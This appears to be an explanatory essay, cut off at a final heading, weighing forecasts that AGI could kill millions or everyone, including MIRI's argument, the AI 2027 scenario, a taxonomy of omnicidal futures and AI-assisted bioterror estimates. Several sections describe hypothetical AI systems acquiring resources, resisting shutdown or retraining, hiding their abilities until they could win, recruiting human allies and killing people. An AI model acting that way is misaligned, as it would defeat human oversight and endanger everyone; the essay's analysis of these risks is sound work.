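# Would artificial general intelligence cause millions of deaths? The arguments, the objections and the evidence

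## What the forecasts claim and how deaths are counted

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do nearly all intellectual work at least as well as skilled people. Several companies are trying to build it. For years some of their own researchers have said that AGI, or the stronger systems that might follow it, could kill millions of people or everyone. Few people outside the field took much notice until September 2026, when the general public became aware of these warnings.

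On September 8 Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude. He had spent three years there and at OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, working on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a language model. In a thread on X he accused both companies of "gambling with our lives" and wrote that the people building AI believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade." Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's work on alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the aims people intend), replied that Coxon was correct and put the chance of AI killing all humans at ">10% within the next decade." He added that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every field. Maxwell (2026), in *Anthropic Researcher Says There's 10% Chance of AI Killing 'All Humans'*, reprinted both posts and noted that Hubinger considers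 the risk from existing models low. The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* points out that the figure is Hubinger's own and not a company forecast. GDN Online reported that Hubinger did not explain how AI would wipe people out.

Coxon gave a date but no probability, while Hubinger gave a 10% probability over a longer period, the decade from September 2026 to September 2036. Some commentators combined the two forecasts. Chen (2026), in *10% Chance AI Kills Us by 2030, Warns Jacob Coxon*, attached Hubinger's probability to Coxon's date and attributed the result to Coxon, although the article gives Hubinger's time frame correctly further down. The Rundown AI, in *Anthropic exit raises doubts about its safety message*, correctly reported that Hubinger's forecast covers the longer period. If the 10% risk were spread evenly across the decade, the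 risk by the end of 2030 would be only a little over 4%. Hubinger has not said how he spreads the risk, so readers can't work out his probability for 2030 from his post.

Coxon's post drew over 150 million views within two days, according to Fortune (2026). Many people saw Hubinger's reply as a public-relations blunder, or as fear-based marketing by a company weeks away from going public, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*. The computer scientist Cal Newport made a stronger version of the second charge in an article headlined *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*. Others backed the warning. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and one of the founders of modern AI, told the BBC that 10% "seems a not unreasonable estimate," as Semafor reported in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026).

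By the end of the month, 73% of American adults said they were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival, according to Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* found that concern among liberals had risen from 42% in 2023 to 61%, while concern among conservatives had barely changed, from 45% to 44%.

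### What the words mean

Much of the quarrel over these forecasts comes from people using the same words for different things.

Misuse means deliberately using AI to do harm, for instance to design a pathogen. Misalignment means that an AI system pursues aims its developers and users did not intend. A misaligned system need not be dangerous. A chatbot that flatters its users is misaligned in a small way, and its developer can retrain it. The fear is that misalignment will lead to loss of control, where people can no longer correct, restrain or shut down AI systems. In a Quinnipiac University poll of Americans, 52% were more concerned about humans using AI to harm humanity, and 33% about autonomous AI agents. Hubinger's post was about misalignment.

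Release means making a system available outside its developer, as a service or as files that anyone can download. A dangerous system could exist inside the company for months before the public hears of it. Outsiders mostly can't misuse a system until it is released or stolen, but its developer could lose control of it before then.

Then there is p(doom), insiders' shorthand for a person's probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe. An existential catastrophe is human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of humanity's power over its future. It need not involve any deaths. In practice people stretch the term further. Some mean literal extinction and others include the collapse of civilization, as Axios explained in *Here's how AI could kill us all*. When an interviewer asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, for his p(doom), he said that he hated the term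 and then gave a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly," according to Axios' *Amodei on AI* (2025). That number has no date, and it's hard to say what would have to happen for it to come true. Hubinger's is much more precise: a stated outcome with a deadline. (Whether anyone should put a number on this at all is a separate dispute, and Gold (2026), in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, thinks not.)

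### Has AGI already arrived?

AI in late 2026 is very capable but uneven. Leading models work as agents, carrying out long tasks on their own with tools such as a web browser or a programming environment. In December 2025 the evaluation group METR estimated that Anthropic's best model had about a 50% chance of completing software tasks that take a person nearly five hours, and newer models manage longer ones. Axios describes large leaps over the past year in autonomy, hacking and the ability to speed up AI research. Maxwell notes that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta have all acknowledged that their systems carried out real hacks. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told Axios that models "are getting superhuman in many of their capabilities." However, in February, before those companies disclosed the hacks, the British government published the 2026 *International AI Safety Report*, an expert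 assessment which concluded that existing systems could not cause humanity to lose control.

Nvidia's chief executive has said that "AGI has arrived," according to a headline in the Fox Business article *Anthropic researcher says AI has over 10% chance to 'kill all humans'*. Plenty of people disagree, and much of the disagreement is over the definition. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a study for the research organization RAND, collects at least eight definitions of AGI or closely related concepts. The definition in OpenAI's charter is systems that can do "most economically valuable work" at or above human level, but it doesn't specify which work counts or how much is "most." A stricter definition compares AI with the best professionals in virtually every cognitive task, including learning new skills. Another scores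 AI on ten mental abilities taken from human intelligence testing. OpenAI's GPT-5, a 2025 model, scored 57% on that scale, with long-term memory among its weakest areas. Other definitions depend on whether the system can choose and pursue complex goals without a person specifying the method.

The wording of a question can move a forecast by decades. In one survey of AI researchers that Sarma and colleagues discuss, the median date was 2047 for machines outperforming humans at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labor.

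The AGI label matters less to a question about deaths than it seems to, because someone can accept that AGI is here without accepting any claim about how many people it will kill. Sarma and colleagues point out that dangerous abilities in hacking, biology or persuasion may come before AGI under any definition. Conversely, a system could do most paid work without having the independent drive toward goals that worries people like Hubinger.

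### A ladder of outcomes

"AI could be catastrophic" covers events of wildly different sizes. Four thresholds help to sort them:

- at least 50 deaths, the scale of a bad train crash
- at least one million deaths, a mass-death event
- at least a tenth of humanity, or about 800 million deaths, the usual threshold for a "global catastrophe" in forecasting studies, which also require the deaths to fall within five years
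- extinction

A million deaths is 20,000 times as many as 50, and 800 million is 800 times as many as a million.

Suppose two people forecast the effects of AI up to 2050. The numbers are invented.

| Deaths caused by AI by 2050 | Forecaster A | Forecaster B |
|---|---|---|
| At least 50 | 60% | 60% |
| At least 1 million | 14% | 8% |
| At least 800 million | 12% | 1% |
| Everyone | 10% | 0.1% |

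B's view can be pictured as 1,000 equally likely histories of the next few decades. In 600 of them, AI causes a disaster with at least 50 deaths. In 80 of those 600 the toll reaches a million, in 10 of those 80 it reaches 800 million, and in one of those 10 nobody survives. Any history that reaches a higher toll also counts toward the lower ones, so a higher toll can't be more probable than a lower one. Anyone who gives extinction a higher probability than at least a million deaths, for the same cause and deadline, has made an arithmetic mistake.

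Each threshold means "at least" that many deaths, so the probability of a million deaths includes the probability of extinction. Forecaster A gives a 10% chance to extinction and only a 2% chance to a death toll between one million and 800 million (14% minus 12%). These numbers are consistent, and they are what we would expect from someone who thinks that an AI able and willing to kill a million people would probably not stop there. B's probabilities fall steeply as the death toll rises, as they would for someone thinking mainly of attacks and epidemics, which usually die out or meet resistance. A and B differ by a factor of 100 on extinction but by less than a factor of two on a million deaths, so a news story that reported only their views on whether AI might kill millions would show them more or less in agreement.

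A conclusion about one death threshold doesn't always apply to the others. Hubinger's estimate of a more than 10% chance that everyone dies implies a more than 10% chance of reaching every lower threshold over the same decade. But showing that extinction is extremely unlikely doesn't show that a million deaths are unlikely. Similarly, an accident that killed 50 people would be weak evidence about the highest thresholds.

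### From losing control to losing lives

An AI that took control of the world might kill people because they were in its way, or it might leave most of them alive with no say over their future. The second outcome counts as an existential catastrophe, though its death toll could in principle be zero. A forecast of deaths therefore has to estimate both how likely AI is to take control and how likely it would then be to kill people, and people differ a great deal on how likely the killing is.

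Paul Christiano, a former head of alignment at OpenAI who joined its board the day after Coxon resigned, expects that people who build superintelligence without better alignment will permanently lose control of it. He describes mass death only as a possible result. If people lose control, he wrote in a statement that Axios quoted, "then most people could die."

Christiano's older estimates show how much a forecast can depend on which outcome it covers. On a 2023 podcast he spoke of "a 50/50 chance of doom" shortly after AI reaches human level, and also of a 10–20% chance of an AI takeover that leaves many or most humans dead. TechRadar's *Will AI spell doom for humanity?* put the 50% in its headline. In a fuller breakdown that year, Christiano gave 46% to humanity irreversibly messing up its future within ten years of building powerful AI, 22% to an AI takeover and 11% to most humans dying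 because of one, which implies that a takeover would kill most people half the time. He gave another 9% to most humans dying in other ways that AI brings about, such as a more destructive war, for a total of 20% for most humans dying.

Christiano's estimates of 46%, 22%, 20% and 11% are consistent with each other, and a journalist could have called any of them his p(doom). The extra 9% also raises a question that many forecasts don't address: whether AI caused the deaths if two countries fight a nuclear war over who controls AGI. Christiano counted those deaths, but someone thinking only of rogue machines would not.

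### "If AGI is built" and "by 2050"

Christiano's percentages have a further feature. They describe what happens after somebody builds powerful AI, which makes them conditional forecasts. An unconditional forecast, such as Hubinger's, gives the probability of an outcome by some date and takes into account the chance that nobody builds the technology in time. Multiplication connects the two:

chance of disaster by 2050 = (chance of AGI by 2050) × (chance of disaster by 2050 if AGI comes by then) + (a remainder for disasters without AGI)

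A researcher might think there is a 40% chance of AGI by 2050, and a 30% chance that AGI, if it arrives by then, kills at least 800 million people by that date. Multiplying the two gives a 12% risk. If she also sees a 1% chance that weaker AI kills as many people in the 60% of cases without AGI, that adds 0.6 percentage points, for a total of 12.6%. If she puts the chance of AGI by 2035 at only 10%, the same 30% danger gives a 3% risk from AGI by that year. She could truthfully give 30% as the risk if AGI arrives by 2050, about 13% as the overall risk by 2050 and about 3% as the risk by 2035, and a reader who sees all three figures without those conditions may wrongly conclude that she keeps changing her mind.

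Matching numbers can also hide a disagreement. Suppose one person thinks AGI by 2050 is 80% likely and has a 5% chance of being catastrophic, while another thinks it is 8% likely and has a 50% chance of being catastrophic. Ignoring the cases where AGI isn't built by 2050, both put the risk of catastrophe at 4%. If a company then indisputably built AGI, the first person's estimate would rise to 5% and the second's to 50%. For anyone who agrees with Nvidia's chief executive that AGI has already arrived, adding "if AGI is built" to a forecast doesn't change the estimate. It is then more useful to make the forecast conditional on superintelligence or on the failure of a particular safeguard.

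People also add or drop conditions when they repeat a claim. Maxwell summarized Hubinger's number as the chance of AI killing everyone "without proper safeguards," but Hubinger's post contains no such condition. This matters because if 10% were the danger without safeguards, and safeguards had some chance of working, his overall estimate would have to be lower than 10%.

### Four views

The debate has four positions. The first is that a misaligned superintelligence would take control and kill almost everyone, so nearly all the danger is in the highest death tolls. The second is that people would cause the deaths by using AI to make a pathogen or to attack the systems that a country needs to survive. Critics of both positions call the forecasts exaggerated and say the evidence does not support the assumptions that AI will leap in ability and that everyone else will be helpless. The fourth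 position is that even a small chance of so many deaths is reason enough to act, whatever the exact number.

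## The view that a misaligned superintelligence would kill almost everyone

The best-known case for expecting extinction comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and Nate Soares, its president. MIRI is a nonprofit that has worked on AI alignment for two decades. In September 2025, Yudkowsky and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, where "it" is superintelligence. They don't claim to know when anyone will build it. According to Hiscott's (2025) *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"*, the only prediction they consider easy is that whoever builds superhuman AI will by default lose control of it.

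Yudkowsky and Soares mean the title of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* literally, but their claim is conditional. Adler points out in his review that the argument is not about existing systems and has no force if progress stops short of superintelligence. MIRI's *The Problem*, a shorter essay that makes the same case, puts the chance of extinction at "upward of 90%" if governments do not respond aggressively and soon. Hubinger's 10% estimate covers the period up to a set date and allows for policy responses, so the two figures are not directly comparable.

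Max Harms, an alignment researcher at MIRI, thinks a non-expert who reads one short popular book and comes away as pessimistic as its authors has made a mistake. The authors are pessimistic because they have spent years looking for a way to align superintelligence and haven't found one. That is evidence of a sort, but outsiders can't easily check it.

### The argument in five premises

1. Training shapes how an AI system behaves, but it does not let developers choose the system's aims.
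2. A system that can carry out long and difficult tasks will pursue goals persistently.
3. Almost any goal is easier to reach with more resources and with nobody interfering.
4. A superintelligence would win a conflict with humanity.
5. People would not survive what it did next.

The claim about training, as Soares put it on the podcast Clearer Thinking, is that "you don't get what you train for." Developers make a modern AI by setting up a procedure that adjusts billions of numbers until the outputs score well, not by writing out its decision rules. They mostly can't read the workings of the resulting network. Many different aims could produce the same good scores, including aims that match the developers' wishes only in the situations that came up during training. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to evolution. Natural selection favored leaving descendants, but it gave people tastes that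 used to go along with that, such as a liking for sweet and fatty food, and those tastes now draw people to junk food.

This premise assumes that developers will build superintelligence with something like today's methods, and that they won't find and fix a bad goal in time. MIRI argues that testing an AI when it has no real chance of taking over doesn't show how it would act if it had one, so the method has to work on the first try. The blogger Bentham's Bulldog disagrees. In his review, he gives a 70% chance that ordinary training avoids catastrophic misalignment, and he complains that the book relies on an analogy with evolution without addressing how machine training differs from it. Harms replies that today's models look friendly mostly because they are too weak to do much damage. Experiments and recent incidents provide evidence on this dispute, though none of them involved a superintelligence.

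MIRI calls a system goal-oriented if it persistently changes the world in ways that lead to a specific long-term outcome. This definition doesn't require an inner life. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, the mathematician Timothy Gowers (2026) recalls that his main objection used to be that an AI would need to have wants before it could want to kill anyone. The chess program Stockfish is goal-oriented on a chessboard, because it switches to another plan if an opponent blocks the first, and keeps playing to win whatever the opponent does. MIRI argues that long tasks in a messy world require the same trait, and that companies are deliberately building it in because customers will pay for it.

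This premise assumes that an AI that persists at assigned jobs will come to persist in pursuing a particular state of the world. But an agent can work doggedly on a software project for a week and then halt, without having any goal for what happens the week after. MIRI expects the difference between these two kinds of persistence to fade as tasks get longer and more open-ended. Someone who thinks developers can keep building systems that finish the job and stop will reject the argument at this step.

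### Instrumental convergence

The third premise is called instrumental convergence. An instrumental goal is one that an agent pursues for the sake of something else, and the premise is that agents with very different final goals will pursue similar instrumental ones. In *Instrumental Convergence*, part of the book's online supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares give the example of drivers, who are headed to many different places but nearly all have to stop for fuel.

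Suppose a system's only aim is to prove as many theorems as possible. It will prove more with more computers, none if someone switches it off, and fewer if someone retrains it to do something else. If people build a second superintelligence with a different aim, the two may have to share computers or fight over them. So a system that plans well enough will tend to acquire resources, keep itself running, protect its aim from revision and prevent rivals, even if it has no survival instinct or hostility toward people.

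The example works because "as many as possible" has no limit. A system whose goal was to prove ten theorems would have little use for a whole planet's resources. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that the pressure to acquire resources comes from preferences that nothing can fully satisfy, but they expect a superintelligence to have a great many preferences, and one open-ended one would be enough. The premise also covers only "almost" any goal. A system that deeply cared about people would be an exception. Yudkowsky and Soares agree that such a system is possible, but they don't think anyone knows how to make one. *Extinction Risks from AI* (2024) examines what a model would need to contain to be informative about a stronger version of the claim, that pursuing virtually any goal to the extreme would cause human extinction.

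### Why people would lose

To support the fourth premise, MIRI asks readers to picture a small nation of brilliant scientists who work around the clock at 10,000 times human speed. Each scientist would do about 190 years of thinking in a week. MIRI considers this a minimum, and expects such a nation to beat humanity for the same reason that a modern army would beat an 11th-century one.

Running experiments and building factories also take time, however fast a system thinks. MIRI concedes this but argues that a fast enough thinker would find ways around the delays, such as simulating carefully, running fewer tests, and using very small machines or engineered microbes that can run experiments quickly. It also expects a superintelligence to hide its abilities until it could win. The premise therefore assumes that thinking is the main limit on science, that the system can get things done in the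 physical world, and that people neither notice in time nor have a comparable system on their side.

Some people hope that several superintelligences would keep each other in check. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that the systems could instead form a coalition, divide the resources among themselves and keep newcomers out. Harms adds that the core argument does not depend on how suddenly AI improves. That may be true of the final contest, but slower improvement would give people more chances to notice problems beforehand. In its review of the book, Lawfare lists three questions that the authors leave open: what happens before the first superhuman system, how hard alignment is, and whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity.

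### Multiplying the steps

An argument that needs five premises to be true is less likely to hold than any one of them. If each premise has a 90% chance of being true, given that the earlier ones are, the chance that all five are true is 59%. If each has an 80% chance, it is 33%.

Bentham's Bulldog does a calculation like this with his own five stages. He gives a 10% chance that nobody ever builds superintelligent agents, a 70% chance that ordinary training keeps them safe, a 70% chance that better methods work if it doesn't, a 60% chance that a near miss leads people to shut the systems down, and a 20% chance that AI couldn't beat humanity anyway. Disaster requires all five escapes to fail:

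0.9 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.8 ≈ 2.6%

He still regards a risk of that size as appalling. Harms objects that people who split a scenario into stages tend to give each one a moderate-sounding probability, and that with enough stages this makes any outcome look unlikely. Splitting can also make the risk look large. Someone who gives humanity a 99% chance of surviving superintelligence in each of the next 100 years has, perhaps without noticing, put the chance of dying from it at 63%. Harms also says that people don't update enough from one stage to the next. If ordinary training has already failed, the problem is probably hard, which should lower confidence in the better methods too. Cutting both 70% figures to 50% raises the answer from 2.6% to 7.2%.

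The 2.6% also doesn't separate death from disempowerment. Bentham's Bulldog calls it his credence in extinction, but the last stage of his calculation covers AI killing *or otherwise disempowering* everyone. The calculation has no stage for whether an AI that took control would kill people.

### From takeover to deaths

Only the argument's final premise concerns deaths. The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith's well-known argument in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021) omits that premise. Its six premises lead to existential catastrophe, which need not kill anyone. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) likewise treats extinction, the collapse of civilization and permanent disempowerment as separate endpoints, and argues that extinction needs its own analysis. There are three main routes from lost control to mass death.

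An AI might kill people to remove a threat. According to MIRI, the main danger people would pose to a superintelligence is that they could build another one. This motive is strongest early on, while the system's position is still insecure, and weakens as people become less able to act. Killing isn't strictly necessary, since taking away the advanced chips and the factories that make them would also remove the threat of a rival. MIRI claims that a superintelligence with an easy and permanent way to eliminate its rivals would probably use it, so the argument for killing depends heavily on whether killing everyone would be easier than disarming them.

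In the second route, a superintelligence kills people as a side effect of pursuing other goals, much as people clear crabgrass from a construction site without having anything against it. MIRI imagines self-replicating machinery that spreads exponentially, covers the land, takes the energy and gives off so much waste and heat that the planet becomes uninhabitable within a few months. Growth on that scale has no precedent, and the timing is a guess. But if it happened, nothing in the process itself would stop it at a million deaths or at 800 million. People who find this route convincing therefore tend to put nearly all their probability on extinction.

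In a war between human factions backed by AI systems, people would do much of the killing themselves. *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments* (Gibbs, 2026) reports a lecture in which Christiano said that a system trying to escape control could "recruit human allies" or "play off humans with conflicting goals." He added that an ordinary person might not be able to tell whether AI, a government or a technology company was causing the trouble. The death toll could be almost any size. The Second World War killed about 3% of the people then alive. The same share today would be roughly 250 million people, far above the threshold for a mass-death event but well below a tenth of humanity.

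### Why it might leave people alive

The best reason to doubt the final premise is that a superintelligence might spare people even if it had only a very weak preference for keeping them alive. Earth intercepts less than one part in two billion of the Sun's light, so a superintelligence that could build across the solar system would lose almost nothing by leaving the planet alone.

Such a preference could arise in several ways. People spend money protecting animals that are of no use to them, and a system that learned from human writing might pick up a faint version of that concern. It might also keep people alive as a precaution, in case it later met someone powerful who cared how it had treated them. A more familiar suggestion is that it could gain from trading with people. This relies on comparative advantage, the economic result that even someone who is better at everything can gain by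 trading with someone who is worse.

In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, Yudkowsky disputes the argument that a superintelligence would spare people because it could gain by trading with them. Comparative advantage did not stop horses from being sent to glue factories once people had cars. The theory shows that trading with others is better than doing without their work, but not that it is better than taking what they have. He is right about this, so our usefulness is not a good reason to expect a superintelligence to spare us.

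His and Soares's reply to the objection that an AI might care weakly about people is less decisive. *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?* argues that caring about people in the right way is a very small target. An AI might preserve a version of humanity that it had edited to suit itself. It might grant every wish until somebody wished for the end of the world, or decide that worms count as people and build a paradise for worms. They make a good case that a slightly caring AI would not give people a *good* future, but in several of their examples people are still alive, in miserable or bizarre conditions. They also argue that even a small enclosure of surviving humans is unlikely, because the AI's other preferences would distort any concern it had for people. They call this their "top guess," and it has less support than the claims about training and instrumental convergence.

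The argument that a superintelligence could spare people using few of its resources is also incomplete, because it assumes the system has already won and has the solar system to build in. In its first months it would have only Earth, where people might still shut it down, and sparing them could mean delay or defeat. Hundreds of millions could die in the fighting, or from uncontrolled pollution, before the system could spare people with little effort or risk. The reasons for expecting an AI to spare people therefore count much more against extinction than against a million deaths.

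### Christiano's statements

Christiano has distinguished takeover from deaths in his recent statements, as he did in his 2023 estimates. In September 2026 he warned of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control" and estimated the risk at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three. Semafor quoted him as saying "most people could die" but left out the "if" that came before it, and ran the quote under a headline about human extinction.

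Christiano went into more detail in November, when he gave the Hinton Lectures in Toronto, an annual series that Geoffrey Hinton hosts. Wells (2026), in *Driverless*, quotes the opening at length. Christiano defined a takeover as a situation in which AI systems pursuing their own goals are in control and nobody can stop them, any more than one person could stop the US military. He thought it "reasonably likely many people would die during that transition," or soon afterward if people could not keep the environment habitable. Even if nobody died, he said, a takeover would more or less end human self-determination. Wells's subheading attributes to him the claim that AI "will probably kill most of us," which is stronger than anything in the passage.

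Christiano also told the audience that for most of them "the most likely reason they will die is because of an AI accident." Gibbs (2026) used the claim as its headline, *AI accident is most likely reason you will die*. The most likely cause of death can have a probability well under 50%, so this is not necessarily a forecast that most of them will die this way. Cancer, the leading cause in Canada, accounts for about a quarter of deaths there. If a listener had a 21% chance of dying because of AI, and cancer accounted for roughly a quarter of the remaining 79%, the chance of dying from cancer would be about 20%, and AI would be the most likely cause.

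Christiano's figures for takeover also come with conditions. In Toronto he called a takeover within three years "something like a coin flip" if development continues as fast as possible. That is much higher than the September figure of 15%, which allowed for the chance that developers or governments slow down. A week later he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that the risk over the next year looked "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk," and significantly higher than 10% if developers race ahead without precautions (Patel 2026, *Paul Christiano*). Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, reads this as an estimate of 10%. It may be one, and Christiano did point to new reasons for alarm, including hundreds of mathematical results from OpenAI and Anthropic systems in about a month. But he was speaking loosely, and the remark could also fit his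 earlier estimate of 4%, which is proportionally closer to 10% than to 1%.

These November figures are probabilities of a takeover, not of dying in one. In 2023, Christiano thought a takeover would have a 50% chance of killing most people. He has not said whether he still believes this, but if he does, a 10% risk of takeover would mean a 5% risk of most people dying that way within a year.

### *AI 2027*

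*AI 2027* is a detailed scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, published with four co-authors in April 2025. In it, AI takes over most of the AI research at a leading American company, which then finds signs that its best system is misaligned. The scenario splits into two endings from that point.

In the "race" ending, the company keeps going because a Chinese competitor is only months behind. Its systems design more capable successors, which the government comes to rely on. The American and Chinese AIs eventually make a deal that serves neither country's people. Robot factories multiply, and for a few years life is comfortable. Around 2030, the AI decides people are in the way of further expansion and kills almost all of them with engineered pathogens. In the other ending, the company slows down and switches to systems it can monitor. People survive, but a small group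 ends up with enormous power.

The race ending presents most of Yudkowsky and Soares's premises as a sequence of events. In it, the takeover comes years before anyone dies, and most people don't notice that they have lost control.

Kokotajlo and his coauthors wrote the race ending first, as their best guess at how events would unfold, and added the other to show a more hopeful path. They were less attached to the dates. Kokotajlo's median forecast for AGI was already 2028 when the scenario came out, and late in 2025 he moved it to around 2030. His view of the likely outcome did not change. According to the podcaster Luisa Rodriguez, he expects takeover and extinction by default and gives a better future odds of roughly 25–30%. A scenario this specific is almost certain to be wrong in its details, so its vividness is no reason to think extinction more likely. It is more useful for finding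 the step at which a skeptical reader stops believing the story.

### Extinction without a single rogue AI

Yudkowsky and Soares's argument centers on what a misaligned superintelligence would do. Andrew Critch and Jacob Tsimerman consider a wider range of scenarios in *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Critch is an AI researcher at Berkeley, and Tsimerman is a mathematician who won a Fields Medal in 2026 and then left mathematical research for AI safety. Their paper sorts every event in which AI leads to the death of all or almost all humans according to who, if anyone, meant to kill, and gives one invented example for each category.

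| Who intends to kill | What happens in the example | How most people die |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | Robots gain legal rights, come to dominate work and politics, and turn farmland over to machines | Starvation and pollution |
| States | Governments program "red lines" into AI-run drone fleets, and each violation triggers a larger response | An automated world war |
| Institutions | Self-sufficient robotics companies end up fighting governments | A pathogen that a cornered company releases |
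| Individuals | Small groups rehearse an attack on humanity in simulated worlds | The attack and the conflicts that follow |
| An AI system | Two AI systems seize the internet and many robots, and win a war with the help of human supporters | The war, then the conversion of living things into raw material |

The categories cover every case, because either somebody intended to kill or nobody did. A case counts as intentional even if somebody meant to kill only some people and nearly everyone died as a result. The drone war is therefore an intentional case, although no government wanted extinction.

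Only the last row resembles the scenario in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In the drone war, the machines do exactly what governments programmed them to do, so alignment in the narrow sense of getting AI to follow its owner's instructions would not prevent it. Better safeguards against a rogue superintelligence wouldn't stop the robotics company either. People often dismiss extinction forecasts by showing that one particular story is unlikely, and the differences between these scenarios weaken that argument.

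Still, a list of possible routes doesn't show that any of them is probable. Critch and Tsimerman attach no probabilities to their examples, which they wrote for people who ask "But how?" Some of the details are implausible, such as humanoid robots becoming commonplace from 2027, or governments letting automated wars continue while their own populations die, partly because backing down would look weak. Most wars end with a surrender or a settlement, so the war scenarios also need some reason for the killing to continue until almost nobody is left.

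The example in which nobody intends to kill differs most from Yudkowsky and Soares's account, since it involves no secret plan or decisive battle. Companies use AI first for correspondence, then to replace workers. Voters elect AI politicians because they govern well. Once robots are the main producers, consumers and voters, human needs have little influence on markets or elections, and solar panels become a more profitable use of land than crops. Violent uprisings fail, and most of the remaining people starve within a few years of the end of farming.

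Researchers call the first part of this process gradual disempowerment, after a 2025 paper by Jan Kulveit and colleagues on how people might slowly lose control of politics, the economy and culture. Christiano described something similar in 2023, when he told an interviewer that the most likely way for people to die was "not A.I. comes out of the blue and kills everyone" (Fortune, 2023). He worried about a society that could no longer function without AI. A slow decline would give people years to object, but it might never produce an emergency that made everyone act at once. It could also stop at disempowerment, leaving people fed and housed but powerless. For it to end in mass death, governments would have to let the food supply fail while their citizens were starving. In Critch and Tsimerman's scenario, this happens after machines have been given most of the votes.

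## The view that people armed with AI would kill millions

An AI system that does exactly what its user asks can still cause mass death if the user wants help killing people. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei supposes that developers have solved alignment and that anyone can rent a genius-level AI that obeys them. Most customers would use it well, but he worries about the few who want to kill a great many people and currently can't.

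Killing on that scale takes both motive and ability, and Amodei thinks the two rarely occur in the same person. Someone able to release a plague probably has a doctorate in molecular biology, a promising career and a lot to lose, while people who want to kill strangers in large numbers usually lack the skill and discipline to do it. There have been exceptions, such as the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, which killed 14 people with nerve gas on the Tokyo subway in 1995. But even Aum did not manage to attack anyone with a contagious disease. Amodei fears that AI will give the "disturbed loner" the abilities of an expert.

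The philosopher Nick Bostrom made a more general version of the argument in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He imagines that anyone could set off a nuclear explosion with some glass, a piece of metal and a battery. In that world, he thinks, hundreds of people would each destroy a city, out of hatred, delusion, revenge or curiosity. Real nuclear weapons are much harder to make, which he regards as luck. He calls people who would destroy civilization even at great cost to themselves the "apocalyptic residual," and argues that we are safe from them only as long as they lack the means.

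### The argument as a formula

The argument multiplies four numbers:

expected attacks per year = people with intent × share who gain the ability × share who try × chance of success

"Intent" means wanting to kill on a huge scale, and "trying" means starting work on it in a given year. The numbers below are invented.

| | Without AI | AI removes the main barrier | AI helps only with planning |
|---|---|---|---|
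| People with intent | 10,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Share with the ability | 0.1% | 10% | 0.2% |
| Share of those who try each year | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| Chance that an attempt succeeds | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Expected successful attacks per year | 0.01 | 1 | 0.02 |

In this example, the world suffers one successful attack per century without AI and one per year if AI removes the main barrier, even though nobody has become more murderous. Doubling any of the four numbers doubles the result. The share of people with the ability matters most at first because it starts so low that it can rise a thousandfold, whereas a 10% chance of success can rise only tenfold. Once a tenth of these people have the ability, the share who try has the most room to grow, and safety depends on 99% of able would-be killers doing nothing in any given year.

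Amodei writes that Anthropic's measurements in mid-2025 suggested its models might be doubling or tripling the likelihood of success in several relevant areas. A tripling would raise the first column from 0.01 attacks per year to 0.03, still far below 1. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) rates it "highly likely" that the transfer of AI capabilities will make attacks succeed more often, but "unlikely" that it will lead to more attempts. AI may affect computer attacks differently. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) models nine scenarios and finds that AI raises the risk in seven. The increase comes from more attackers, more attempts, higher success rates and more damage, and none of these is the main cause. Its authors advise against basing decisions on their exact numbers.

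*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) applies a similar formula to one kind of attack, in which up to five people acting on their own start an epidemic that kills more than 10,000. Righetti, a researcher at the policy institute GovAI, supposes that AI enables another 10% of people with science or engineering degrees to do the laboratory work and also helps them plan. He estimates that, without new countermeasures, this would raise the chance of such an epidemic from 0.15% to 1.0% a year and expected deaths from 2,000 to 14,000 a year. His 90% range for the 1.0% figure is 0.15% to 13%. Six experts and five superforecasters (people with a proven record in forecasting tournaments) reviewed the model, and their median estimates were a little lower, rising from 0.1% to 0.6%.

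A 1% annual risk lasting ten years would add up to almost 10%. This is close to Hubinger's number, but the outcome is very different. Righetti's central estimate is that an epidemic, if it took off, would kill 2.5 million people, with a range from 100,000 to 10 million. An argument of this kind can support a serious risk of a mass-death event while adding very little to the estimated risk of extinction.

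Righetti and Amodei disagree about who would attack. In Righetti's model, eleven times as many people could make a virus and avoid being stopped once they have AI, but the risk rises only sevenfold because he assumes that the newly able are less likely to try. He estimates that about 0.3 per million biologists with doctorates would try each year, compared with 0.06 per million science graduates with AI help. Amodei suspects that the people who lack the ability are the ones with the motive. If he is right, spreading the ability would raise the risk more than Righetti's model implies. Both are mostly guessing, because there are so few past cases.

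### What the argument assumes

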